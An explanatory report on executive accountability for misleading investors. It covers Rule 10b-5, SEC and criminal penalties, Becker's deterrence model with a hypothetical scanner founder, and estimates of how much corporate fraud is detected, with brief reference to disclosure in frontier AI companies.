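# Executive accountability for misleading investors and the public: why penalties deter weakly, and what disclosure rules could do in frontier AI

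## What counts as misleading investors, and when would a penalty deter it?

Securities fraud is deception that leads people to buy or sell shares or other investments on false terms. In the United States, an executive who commits it risks civil penalties, private lawsuits, a ban from running public companies, and prison. Deterrence is one of the main reasons for these sanctions, because an executive who expects to lose more than they gain by lying has a reason not to lie. Yet corporate fraud remains common, and scholars disagree about why. Some find that executives lose heavily once a regulator catches them, while others find that executives often gain more from misconduct than they lose. The disagreement matters for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they raise money on claims about their systems' abilities and safety that outsiders can rarely check.

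In a hypothetical case, Ruth Hadley founded and runs Pellam, a private company that makes a handheld scanner for finding hairline cracks in aircraft wings. Pellam is raising money from a few investment funds, and Hadley is selling them some of her own shares in the same deal. She tells the funds that the scanner finds 98% of cracks. In Pellam's own tests it found only 60%, and Hadley has read the results.

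### What the law forbids

Hadley's main problem is Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law through civil cases. *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, the rule's text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers fraudulent schemes in general. The clause that matters for Hadley makes it unlawful for "any person" to state a material fact falsely, or to omit a material fact when the omission makes the person's statements misleading. The conduct must also be connected with "the purchase or sale of any security".

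The 98% figure is a plain falsehood, and a more careful executive would avoid stating one. She might instead tell the funds, truthfully, that the scanner found every crack in a trial at an airline's hangar, but not mention that her engineers had picked twelve panels with unusually large cracks. That would be a half-truth, a statement that is true but misleading because of what it leaves out. Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths as well as lies.

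By contrast, a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing, cannot support a private claim under this part of the rule, even if another SEC regulation required the company to disclose the fact. The U.S. Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. An international rule was about to cap the sulfur in ship fuel at 0.5%, and the company's offering documents did not discuss it. In 2018 the company announced that customers were contracting for less storage, its share price fell 41%, and an investor sued.

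Public companies have other reasons to disclose. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure regulations, and the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for omitting a required fact from a registration statement, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Pellam is private, has filed no registration statement and owes the SEC no regular reports, so those duties do not apply to it. Hadley still could not lawfully have kept quiet about the scanner's accuracy, because she is selling her own shares. An insider who knows material facts that the other side of the trade does not must either disclose them or refrain from trading. Courts treat a breach of that duty as fraud under the other parts of Rule 10b-5, in private companies as well as public ones. In practice, investors also tend to ask before making a large investment, and any answer she gives counts as a statement.

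The false or missing fact must also be material, which means important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Supreme Court requires that the fact be likely to have "significantly altered the total mix of information" that investors had. There is no numerical threshold. Duane Morris was describing a suit against Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, for not disclosing a possible link between Zicam and loss of smell. The Court decided that investors could show the link was material without statistically significant evidence of it. Hadley would therefore be unlikely to succeed by arguing that Pellam's tests were too small to prove anything. She would have been safer with vague praise such as "a revolutionary scanner," which courts seldom treat as material because no sensible investor relies on it.

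The law also requires that Hadley intended to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. *Financial reporting fraud and other forms of misconduct*, a review of research in law, accounting and finance, avoids the word because the twelve regional appeals courts look at different factors. Some judges ask only whether the speaker departed to an extreme degree from what a reasonable person would have done. Most courts also require that the speaker knew, or must have known, that there was a danger of misleading investors. Hadley has read the test results, so her conduct meets any of these standards. An executive who had told her engineers never to send her bad news would be a harder case, and courts might reach different conclusions about her.

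The rule isn't limited to companies listed on a stock exchange, and the best-known real case resembles Hadley's. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) reports that in March 2018 the agency accused a private blood-testing company and its two top executives of raising more than $700 million through false claims. The complaints alleged that Theranos had led investors to believe its portable analyser could run comprehensive tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The machine could complete only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran the vast majority of its patients' tests on commercial analysers made by other firms. The executives also claimed that the company would bring in more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but it brought in a little over $100,000. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, settled without admitting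 or denying the allegations. Announcing the case, one SEC official said there was "no exemption" for a company because it is non-public or at an early stage. Another said that innovators must tell investors what their technology can do today, "not just what they hope it might do someday".

People other than investors rely on what Hadley says. Airlines may buy the scanner because of the 98% figure, mechanics will use it, and passengers will fly on planes whose wings it has passed. Neither they nor Pellam's staff can sue under Rule 10b-5 unless they also traded Pellam's shares. Even an investor who kept existing shares because of the claim cannot bring a private suit under the rule.

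Securities law gives these groups some indirect protection. Investors also see boasts made in interviews and advertisements, and the SEC cited media articles as one of the ways Theranos had deceived its investors. An executive who fears a securities case therefore has some reason to be accurate in all public statements. The protection fails when a false claim endangers the public but barely affects the value of the shares. It can also fail at trial, as when a federal jury in 2022 convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients.

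### Who can act, and what each can impose

The SEC can compel Hadley to hand over documents and testify, and can then sue her personally as well as Pellam. Under the U.S. Code, a federal court can order her to stop, make her give up the profit she made from the violation (disgorgement), and impose a civil penalty. The highest penalty tier covers fraud that causes substantial losses to others or a significant risk of them. Its maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or the defendant's gross gain, whichever is greater. The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets the fixed sum at $236,451 for an individual. The sum normally rises each January, but the SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) kept it unchanged because a government shutdown in late 2025 left statisticians without the price data for the update.

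The SEC can seek disgorgement even if no investor lost money. Appeals courts disagreed about this until June 4, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that investor loss is not required (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). If a larger firm bought Pellam at a high price before anyone had tested the scanner properly, Hadley's investors would make money, but the SEC could still seek her profit. It has ten years to bring that claim if the violation involved scienter and five if it did not.

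A court can also issue an officer-and-director bar if the defendant's conduct shows that she is unfit to serve. The bar applies only to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, so Hadley could keep running Pellam or start another private company. Holmes's ten-year bar likewise covered only public companies, but her settlement also required her to pay $500,000, return 18.9 million shares and give up voting control of Theranos.

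Only prosecutors can seek prison. The SEC may pass its evidence to the Attorney General, who decides whether to bring criminal charges. The U.S. Code's section on *Penalties* (2022) allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million for an individual who willfully breaks the securities laws of 1934 or the rules under them, including Rule 10b-5. Congress raised those maximums in 2002 from ten years and $1 million. *Securities Fraud*, a survey of the federal law, describes the criminal offence as the civil one plus proof that the defendant acted willfully.

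Prosecutors can use two other statutes. Wire fraud, in the U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television*, also carries up to 20 years. It covers any scheme to get money or property by false pretences that uses electronic communication across state lines. The victims need not have bought securities, so the airlines that paid for Pellam's scanners could count. A separate securities fraud offence, in the U.S. Code (2011), carries up to 25 years but covers only securities of companies that have registered them or must report to the SEC, which excludes most private firms.

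Private investors can seek only money from Hadley. Their task is harder than the SEC's because they must show that they relied on the misleading statement and that it caused them a loss, and they must set out the evidence of scienter in unusual detail at the start of the case. When the company is public, they usually bring a securities class action, a suit on behalf of everyone who traded while the statement was allegedly misleading. Companies and their insurers often pay much of the bill.

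State attorneys general enforce state securities laws, and *Securities Fraud* notes that violating these laws can also bring criminal liability. The attorneys general have different powers in each state. New York's are unusually broad, since its attorney general can win a civil securities fraud case without proving scienter. State attorneys general also enforce consumer protection statutes, which, unlike securities law, directly cover Pellam's customers. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims in commerce. It can name an executive personally and obtain an order against her, but it can generally collect civil penalties only if she breaks that order or has violated one of its specific trade rules.

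### When a penalty deters

A maximum penalty is a poor guide to what an offender should expect to pay, since many offenders pay nothing. The standard way of allowing for this comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the decision to offend like any other economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. On this account offenders do not need an unusual psychology; they simply face different costs and benefits from other people. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

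EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. For a person who is indifferent to risk, what matters is the expected income, Y − pf.

Corporate fraud calls for two additions that are not in Becker's equation: other people may pay part of the sanction, and the sanction usually comes years after the gain. With both included, and with an honest alternative that would have brought the executive nothing extra, a fraud pays a calculating executive when

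G > p(1 − i)S / (1 + r)^t

G is her personal gain. p is the detection probability, the chance that anyone ever discovers the fraud, assuming for simplicity that discovery always leads to a sanction. S is everything she then loses, including the gain if she has to return it. i is the share that others pay, r is the rate at which she discounts future money, and t is the number of years until payment.

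Suppose the false accuracy figure adds $6 million to what Hadley gets for her own shares. If the SEC catches her, she must return the $6 million and pay the same amount again as a penalty, so S is $12 million. Suppose also that the chance of detection is one in three, which is close to one well-known estimate for large US public companies, and assume for now that she pays everything herself and at once. The expected sanction is then a third of $12 million, or $4 million, so she still profits by $2 million on average. To remove that profit, the sanction would have to be $18 million, three times her gain. She would return the $6 million and pay a $12 million penalty.

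The $12 million figure has a basis in the statute. When a court measures the civil penalty by the defendant's gain, the maximum penalty equals the gain, and disgorgement takes the same amount again. An executive who faces only the SEC therefore stands to lose about twice what she made, which removes the expected profit only if the chance of detection is at least one half. A court could impose more by counting many separate violations and applying the fixed sum to each. With disgorgement and no penalty, she only has to return the money if caught, so lying is profitable on average at any detection rate below 100%.

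Delay weakens the sanction further. If Hadley pays five years later and discounts at 8% a year, $12 million is worth about $8.2 million to her on the day she lies, and the expected sanction drops from $4 million to about $2.7 million. Courts usually add interest to disgorgement, which offsets part of this drop. In the table, the gain is fixed at $6 million and the expected sanction is based on an S of $12 million.

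| Case | Expected sanction | Sanction needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 1 in 3, Hadley pays everything at once | $4.0m | $18.0m |
| Detection 1 in 3, payment after five years at 8% | $2.7m | $26.4m |
| Detection 1 in 3, payment after five years, others pay half | $1.4m | $52.9m |
| Detection 1 in 2, Hadley pays everything at once | $6.0m | $12.0m |

Prison can change these sums a great deal. Becker calculated its cost to a prisoner by adding the earnings they forgo, discounted for time, to the value they place on lost freedom and consumption. The same sentence therefore costs more to people who earn more. If Hadley's pay is $2 million a year, three years in prison cost her roughly $6 million in earnings alone. Added to the $12 million, that brings the sanction to the $18 million at which her fraud stops paying, without counting the value she places on her freedom. This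 calculation works only if detection always leads to prison.

Doubling p has the same effect in the formula as doubling S, but the two may affect a real person differently because people differ in how they feel about risk. With a one-in-three chance of losing $12 million, Hadley ends up either $6 million ahead or $6 million behind. With a two-in-three chance of losing $6 million, she ends up either $6 million ahead or where she started. In both cases the expected sanction is $4 million and her average profit is $2 million. A cautious executive would find the rare, heavy penalty more frightening, while one who likes risk would be deterred more by the frequent, lighter one. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and that in his model this implies offenders, on balance, like risk. He cited estimates for seven serious felonies, from murder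 to car theft, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Fraud was not among them, so the estimates are weak evidence about chief executives.

The choice between p and S also affects public spending. Catching people requires paying for investigators and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection. In a later lecture, Becker observed that a government could spend less on catching criminals and keep the expected punishment the same by punishing those it convicted more harshly, although it would lose some deterrence among people who like risk. This approach is limited for fraud by executives, because the law caps most penalties and no court can collect more than the defendant has. If the chance of catching Hadley were one in twenty, it would take a $120 million sanction to remove her profit, and she may not have that much. Once the penalty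 can't be raised further, only a higher chance of detection or a smaller gain from lying can make the fraud unprofitable.

All of this assumes that Hadley weighs the risk of punishment. Becker said his approach requires only that people offend less as the probability or size of the punishment rises, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate very quickly. But an executive can respond this way only if she has detection and punishment somewhere in mind when she speaks. Hadley may instead be convinced that her engineers will fix the scanner by spring, and may think the 98% figure is just slightly early. Some research on convicted executives suggests that few of them weighed the odds at all, and a larger fine will not deter someone who never thinks about getting caught.

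## How much corporate fraud is ever found?

The calculations for Hadley assumed a one-in-three chance that someone discovers her fraud. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because it is the number of frauds discovered divided by the number committed. Lawsuits, SEC cases and corrected accounts show how many were discovered, but a fraud that stays hidden leaves no record. If no customer ever tests the scanner properly, Pellam will look honest in any researcher's data. Even known cases are hard to count. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) used hand-collected details of 1,099 SEC cases to examine biases in four popular databases.

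Researchers have tried to get round the problem by surveying finance chiefs, searching accounts for suspicious patterns, and modelling how executives decide whether to manipulate earnings. The one-in-three figure comes from a different approach, which relies on a sudden change in scrutiny. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) examines the fraud that came to light at Arthur Andersen's clients after the accounting firm collapsed.

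### The Arthur Andersen comparison

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. One of them was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in the autumn of 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the accounts they took over. Journalists, the companies' own boards and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar fraud.

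Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so fear of it cannot have changed how many there were.

Let F be the share of companies committing fraud and d the chance that a fraud comes to light under normal scrutiny. Among companies with other auditors, the share that someone catches is F × d. Now assume that Andersen's clients committed fraud at the same rate, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share caught among them is then simply F. Dividing one by the other removes F, which nobody can see, and leaves two numbers that anyone can count:

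d = share caught among other companies / share caught among former Andersen clients

If frauds came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of the other companies, d would be one third.

The extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so this figure is an upper bound. Suppose that 5% of companies in both groups were committing fraud, and that the searches at Andersen's former clients found three fifths of it. The observed shares would still be 3% and 1%, but the true rate of normal detection would be one in five. Companies with other auditors probably also faced closer scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would raise their 1% above its normal level and bias the estimate upward too. Since F is the share caught divided by d, an upper bound on d gives a lower bound on F.

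The bound fails if Andersen's clients were less honest to begin with. More of their frauds would then have come to light simply because there were more to find, and normal detection would be better than the ratio suggests. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Class actions later alleged fraud in those years at 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of other companies. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. If it reflected a real difference in honesty, the detection rate for restatements would rise from 34% to about 40%.

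Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds sooner than they would otherwise have been found, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in those years.

### What counted as fraud

Dyck and colleagues use the word "fraud" loosely. Legally, fraud requires scienter, which only a court can establish. The companies in their data settled before a verdict, so every case is an allegation. They settled partly because directors' and officers' insurance stops protecting executives once a court finds them guilty of fraud. The study used four measures of misconduct, and the answer depends heavily on the measure chosen. The table shows the shares of firms in an average year between 1998 and 2005.

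| Measure | Detection rate | Firms later caught | All firms, at that rate | All firms, at a one-third rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 29% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| SEC accounting cases | 52% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| Securities class actions | 47% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% |

Many restatements correct minor or honest mistakes, so the restatement figures do not mean that two in five large companies were lying. The class actions are closer to what most people mean by securities fraud. Based on them, the study's main estimate is that about 10% of large listed US companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

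For the 10% figure, Dyck and colleagues used a detection rate of 33%, with an interval of 24% to 45%. It combines restatements and auditor-exposed fraud, the two measures that cover what auditors are best placed to find. The rate measured for class actions was 47%, but that is probably too high, because many of these suits concern matters that a new auditor would be unlikely to notice. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, because it had not disclosed that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with Christie's. Extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably left many such cases hidden.

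This is reasonable, but it assumes that a hidden price-fixing scheme is as hard to discover as false accounts. Without that assumption, the comparison supports a floor of about 7%. The evidence behind the 33% is also uneven. Auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds in the comparison, and the detection rate based on them rises from 29% to 59% if communications and transport companies are left out. The restatement result comes from 168 cases and stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is left out.

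Other methods give similar or higher rates of misconduct. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs suggesting that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, although that is not always illegal. They also cite research on stock options from before 2005, when few people knew that companies were backdating them. It found that 12% of companies had given chief executives or directors options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models chief executives who misstate earnings to raise the share price, and estimates their chance of being caught over five years at just under 14%.

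Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using two figures from earlier research. A detected fraud costs a company about 25% of its equity value, and an undetected one costs about 11%. If a third of frauds are detected, the average cost is roughly 16%. With 10% of companies committing fraud, the annual loss is 1.6% of the value of all listed US shares, or $830 billion in 2021.

This is the least secure part of the study. The 11% is how far shares in companies with suspicious accounts lagged behind others over a year, and some of that gap may be overpriced shares returning to a realistic level. The 2021 figure also applies a fraud rate from around 2000 to a much later market. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to prevent another Enron, and Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it reduced fraud. On the other hand, their total leaves out losses to lenders, employees,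 suppliers and customers.

### Why another estimate is much higher

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had targeted for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002, and estimated that between 40% and 80% of misrepresentation is detected. According to Larocco's (2009) digest summary of the paper, the lower figure is a first approximation that divides the number of enforcement actions by the number of restatements, which gives 40.2%. The upper figure assumes that half of all restatements corrected honest mistakes. Excluding those raises the ratio to 80.4%.

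But a company that restates its accounts has already told the public that they were wrong. Dividing enforcement actions by restatements is therefore closer to measuring the chance that the government acts once a misstatement is public. The calculation leaves out misstatements that nobody ever corrected, which the Andersen comparison was designed to estimate.

Both estimates could therefore be roughly right. If a third of frauds come to light, and the government acts on 40% to 80% of those, then between 13% and 27% end in an enforcement action. This range is rough because the two studies cover different years and count different things. The $18 million sanction needed to remove the profit from Hadley's $6 million fraud is based on the assumption that discovery always leads to a sanction. If the chance of a sanction is only 13% to 27%, it would have to be roughly $23 million to $45 million.

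### Who finds fraud, and how long it takes

The SEC discovers few frauds itself. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each to work out who had first exposed it. They credited whoever set events in motion, even if the press called someone else the whistleblower. For Enron, they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Sherron Watkins, the employee usually given the credit.

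In about 30% of cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers and financial analysts exposed about 14% each, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, the SEC 7%, and investors' lawyers 3%. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess because they rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against the shares had been unusually heavy in the three months before the news broke.

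Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside investor has to look for it. Pellam's engineers already know that the scanner finds only 60% of cracks, and an aviation safety inspector might learn this while checking something else. Because Pellam is private, short sellers have no listed shares to bet against and analysts have little reason to study it. Its investors therefore depend more on insiders, customers and regulators than these figures for large listed companies suggest.

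People who know about a fraud often have good reasons to keep quiet. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors when someone else exposed it.

Money appears to persuade some people to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies.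 Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits, which counts against the concern that rewards mainly attract false accusations.

Most frauds that come to light have been running for two or three years. The class actions in the Andersen study allege just under two years of deception on average, and the SEC's accounting cases about three. The five-year delay in the Hadley calculation would therefore leave two or three years for the legal case. These averages exclude undetected frauds, and some frauds last far longer. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years.

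### What the SEC's whistleblower rewards add

Congress extended rewards to securities cases in 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms. Whistleblowers receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. If the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, the SEC starts from the full 30%. It can pay less to someone who took part in the fraud, waited too long to report it or gave little help. If one of Pellam's engineers reported Hadley promptly and the SEC collected $12 million, the engineer could receive up to $3.6 million.

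In fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The year before, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. The totals vary widely because a few awards are very large. In fiscal 2023, the SEC received only 18,000 tips but awarded about $600 million, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). One award in April 2026 made up about a third of the fiscal 2026 total. It was more than $50 million, for a tip that led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).

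The number of tips is a poor measure of how much fraud the programme uncovers. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and only 11% of that year's tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now producing a surge of tips, though the fiscal 2026 total was slightly lower than the year before. Dividing 65 awards by 26,000 tips doesn't give a success rate either, because an award often comes years after the tip.

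The healthcare comparison gives good reason to think that rewards expose some frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, but the SEC's figures do not show how many. The SEC also pays an award only if it brings a case and collects money. In fiscal 2025 one whistleblower saved SEC staff much time on a complicated investigation but received no payment, because the agency had not collected anything when it issued its final order. The SEC is also bringing far fewer cases than it did three years ago, and a tip does little to deter an executive if nobody acts on it. The agency received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff before his investment fraud collapsed in 2008, and it failed to act on them.

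## Does misleading investors pay even for executives who are caught?

How much an executive loses when caught misleading investors depends partly on who discovers the misconduct. The findings of two studies of US executives seem to conflict. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that nearly everyone the government held responsible for false accounts lost their job, and more than a quarter faced criminal charges. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2020) found that about a third of executives still made a net profit after their misconduct was discovered.

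### People the government pursued

Karpoff and colleagues followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Department of Justice identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most were explicitly fired. Companies were more likely to remove people when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and the company was better governed. Of the group, 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years. Many also lost money on their shares, paid SEC fines, or faced restrictions on where they could work next.

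Research on punishment can err by treating every SEC enforcement release about a company's accounts as an action against a wrongdoer. Notes in the 2014 reprint of Karpoff, Lee and Martin's study give the example of Boston Scientific, a medical device company whose Japanese subsidiary had overstated its results. The SEC issued a release about it but disciplined nobody. The founder had stepped down as chief executive about four months after the problem became public, so a researcher who took the release as an action against a wrongdoer would have counted him as punished. Karpoff and colleagues found no evidence that his departure was connected to the problem.

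The 93% figure includes departures until 90 days after the last proceeding, and enforcement took 57 months on average. Some people would have left within five years anyway, although that cannot explain the explicit firings. A larger limitation is that the study measured only what people lost, so it cannot show whether fraud pays. An executive who loses a $1 million job after making $10 million from inflated shares counts as punished but is still better off.

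### Adding up the gains and losses

Amiram and colleagues tried to measure both what executives gained from misconduct and what they lost. They collected three samples of serious misconduct from 2003 to 2016: SEC cases that alleged fraud, 100 class actions, and 100 restatements that caused especially large falls in the share price. Overall, 32.9% of the executives gained more than they lost. The share was 8.1% in the SEC cases, 27.7% in the class actions and 43.5% in the restatements.

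The dollar figures below come from Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal's 2018 draft, which covered 499 executives and found that a smaller share, 25.9%, had profited. Its worked example is the finance chief of OCZ Technology, which sold computer memory and power supplies. According to the SEC's 2015 announcement, OCZ's chief executive had run a scheme to inflate revenue and profit margins. The SEC charged the finance chief separately over weak internal controls and accounting policies, such as recording revenue when products were shipped, before customers had received them. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

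| Item | OCZ finance chief | Average of 499 executives |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and other cash incentive pay | $0.10m | $0.60m |
| Profit from selling shares and options | $0.77m | $1.47m |
| Rise in the value of shares still held | $3.77m | $8.01m |
| **Total gain** | **$4.64m** | **$10.08m** |
| Fall in the value of shares still held | $7.09m | $18.08m |
| Lost future earnings | $1.19m | $9.29m |
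| Less earnings from new jobs | −$0.21m | −$0.82m |
| Fines and disgorgement | $0.13m | $0.13m |
| **Total cost** | **$8.19m** | **$26.68m** |
| **Net result** | **−$3.55m** | **−$16.60m** |

The OCZ example here uses the full list of items in the draft's appendix, which add up to a net loss of $3.55 million. A shorter version in a footnote to the draft gives the same total, but its items add up to only $3.03 million. The footnote counts only one year's pay as the finance chief's lost earnings, leaves out his new job and misprints his trading profit by $50,000.

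The bonus line includes all bonuses and cash incentives an executive received during the misconduct, on the assumption that honest results would have earned none. This probably overstates the gains from fraud. When Amiram and colleagues excluded bonuses entirely, the share of executives who profited fell from 25.9% to 16.8%.

The line for share sales similarly assumes that an honest executive would have sold nothing. It also assumes the shares cost the executive nothing. On the other hand, the draft counts trading profits as zero for the 195 of 499 executives who had no trading records in the database.

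Most of what an executive gains and loses from misconduct comes from shares they kept. OCZ's share price was $3.69 just before the misconduct began, peaked at $10.60 in July 2011, and was $1.16 just after OCZ disclosed the SEC's investigation in November 2012. Its finance chief held about 748,000 shares. The draft counts the rise to the peak as a gain and the fall from the peak as a cost, after adjusting both for movements in the wider market. By this count, he would have been better off if the price had stayed at $3.69.

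If paper gains are excluded, only 14.2% of executives profited, and nobody in the SEC sample did. That test is too harsh, because it still counts as a loss the whole fall in share price from a peak at which the executives never sold. The draft also attributes the entire fall to the misconduct, but OCZ later went bankrupt, so part of its fall may have reflected a failing business.

When a fraud is discovered, the company's share price often falls further than the fraud had raised it. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff and colleagues estimated that for each dollar by which a company inflates its market value, it later loses that dollar and another $3.08, mostly through damage to its reputation. Executives bear part of this loss through the shares they still hold, so they can avoid it by selling before the discovery.

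The draft counts lost earnings only for executives who lost their jobs because of the misconduct, about 39% of the total. It takes an executive's average annual pay, assumes it would have grown by 2.2% a year until age 65, and discounts it at 5.4%. OCZ's finance chief was 64, so he had little future pay to lose. At 50, the average age in the sample, he would have lost roughly $5 million on the same pay. This method overstates the cost for anyone who would have left before 65.

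When an executive received severance pay, Amiram and colleagues say they subtract it from the cost of dismissal. In the OCZ example, they instead assumed that an honest finance chief would have left with a year's pay as severance, and added this to what the actual finance chief lost. They also subtract pay from new jobs. The OCZ finance chief became part-time finance chief of a private consulting firm, and they valued that work at $212,000, the median pay for the post at private companies. Of the executives who lost their jobs, 64% found new ones, usually at small private companies.

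Fines and disgorgement made up less than 2% of his total cost. He also agreed to settlement terms that the table leaves out, giving up a claim to $170,000 of unpaid pay and accepting an officer-and-director bar. The SEC also suspended him from practising before it as an accountant. The chief executive agreed to a $240,000 judgment and an officer-and-director bar, according to the SEC's 2017 announcement.

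These sums were not unusually low. Across the SEC sample, the median for fines and disgorgement was $85,000. The average was $1.78 million, only 9% of the average total cost. For class actions and restatements, the draft assumes that executives paid nothing themselves. This is nearly true for class actions. Correia and Klausner, in *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?*, found that individuals contributed to only 43 of 878 settlements.

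Executives are therefore punished mainly by losing their jobs and by the fall in the share price. Among those who came out ahead, 93% had kept their jobs. In the class actions and restatements, they had also lost much less on their shares. Hadley is selling some of her shares while investors still believe the 98% figure, so she will lose less if Pellam's value falls.

### The chance of detection at which misconduct breaks even

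The draft's averages make it possible to repeat the Hadley calculation with real data. Misconduct breaks even when the chance of detection equals the average gain divided by the average cost of discovery:

p = $10.08 million / $26.68 million ≈ 38%

Below that rate, misconduct is profitable on average. The table gives the same calculation for each sample. Its last two columns show the share of executives who profited even though they were caught.

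| Sample | Executives | Average gain | Average cost | Break-even chance | Profited, 2018 draft | Profited, 2020 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cases | 37 | $5.3m | $20.0m | 27% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Class actions | 253 | $13.4m | $38.5m | 35% | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Restatements | 209 | $6.9m | $13.5m | 51% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| All | 499 | $10.1m | $26.7m | 38% | 25.9% | 32.9% |

With a one-in-three chance of detection, the average executive would gain $10.1 million from misleading investors and expect to lose $8.9 million, for an expected profit of about $1.2 million. But estimates of the chance of detection from the Andersen comparison range from 24% to 45%, and at 45% the average executive would have an expected net loss of about $1.9 million.

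The result also depends on whether an executive whose fraud stays hidden keeps the paper gain, which happens only if the share price stays near its peak or the executive sells before it falls. If the price instead drifts back to where it started, the average gain is only the $2.1 million from bonuses and share sales. The cost of discovery also falls, to $18.7 million, because it now includes only the drop below the starting price. Misconduct would then break even if about 11% of cases were detected, and would lose money on average if one in three were.

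A few very large fortunes dominate the averages, so the averages are a poor guide to most of these executives. The median gain was $0.9 million and the median cost was $4.4 million. In the SEC sample, if the chance of detection were 25%, misconduct would be slightly profitable on average, but only 22% of the executives would have expected to profit.

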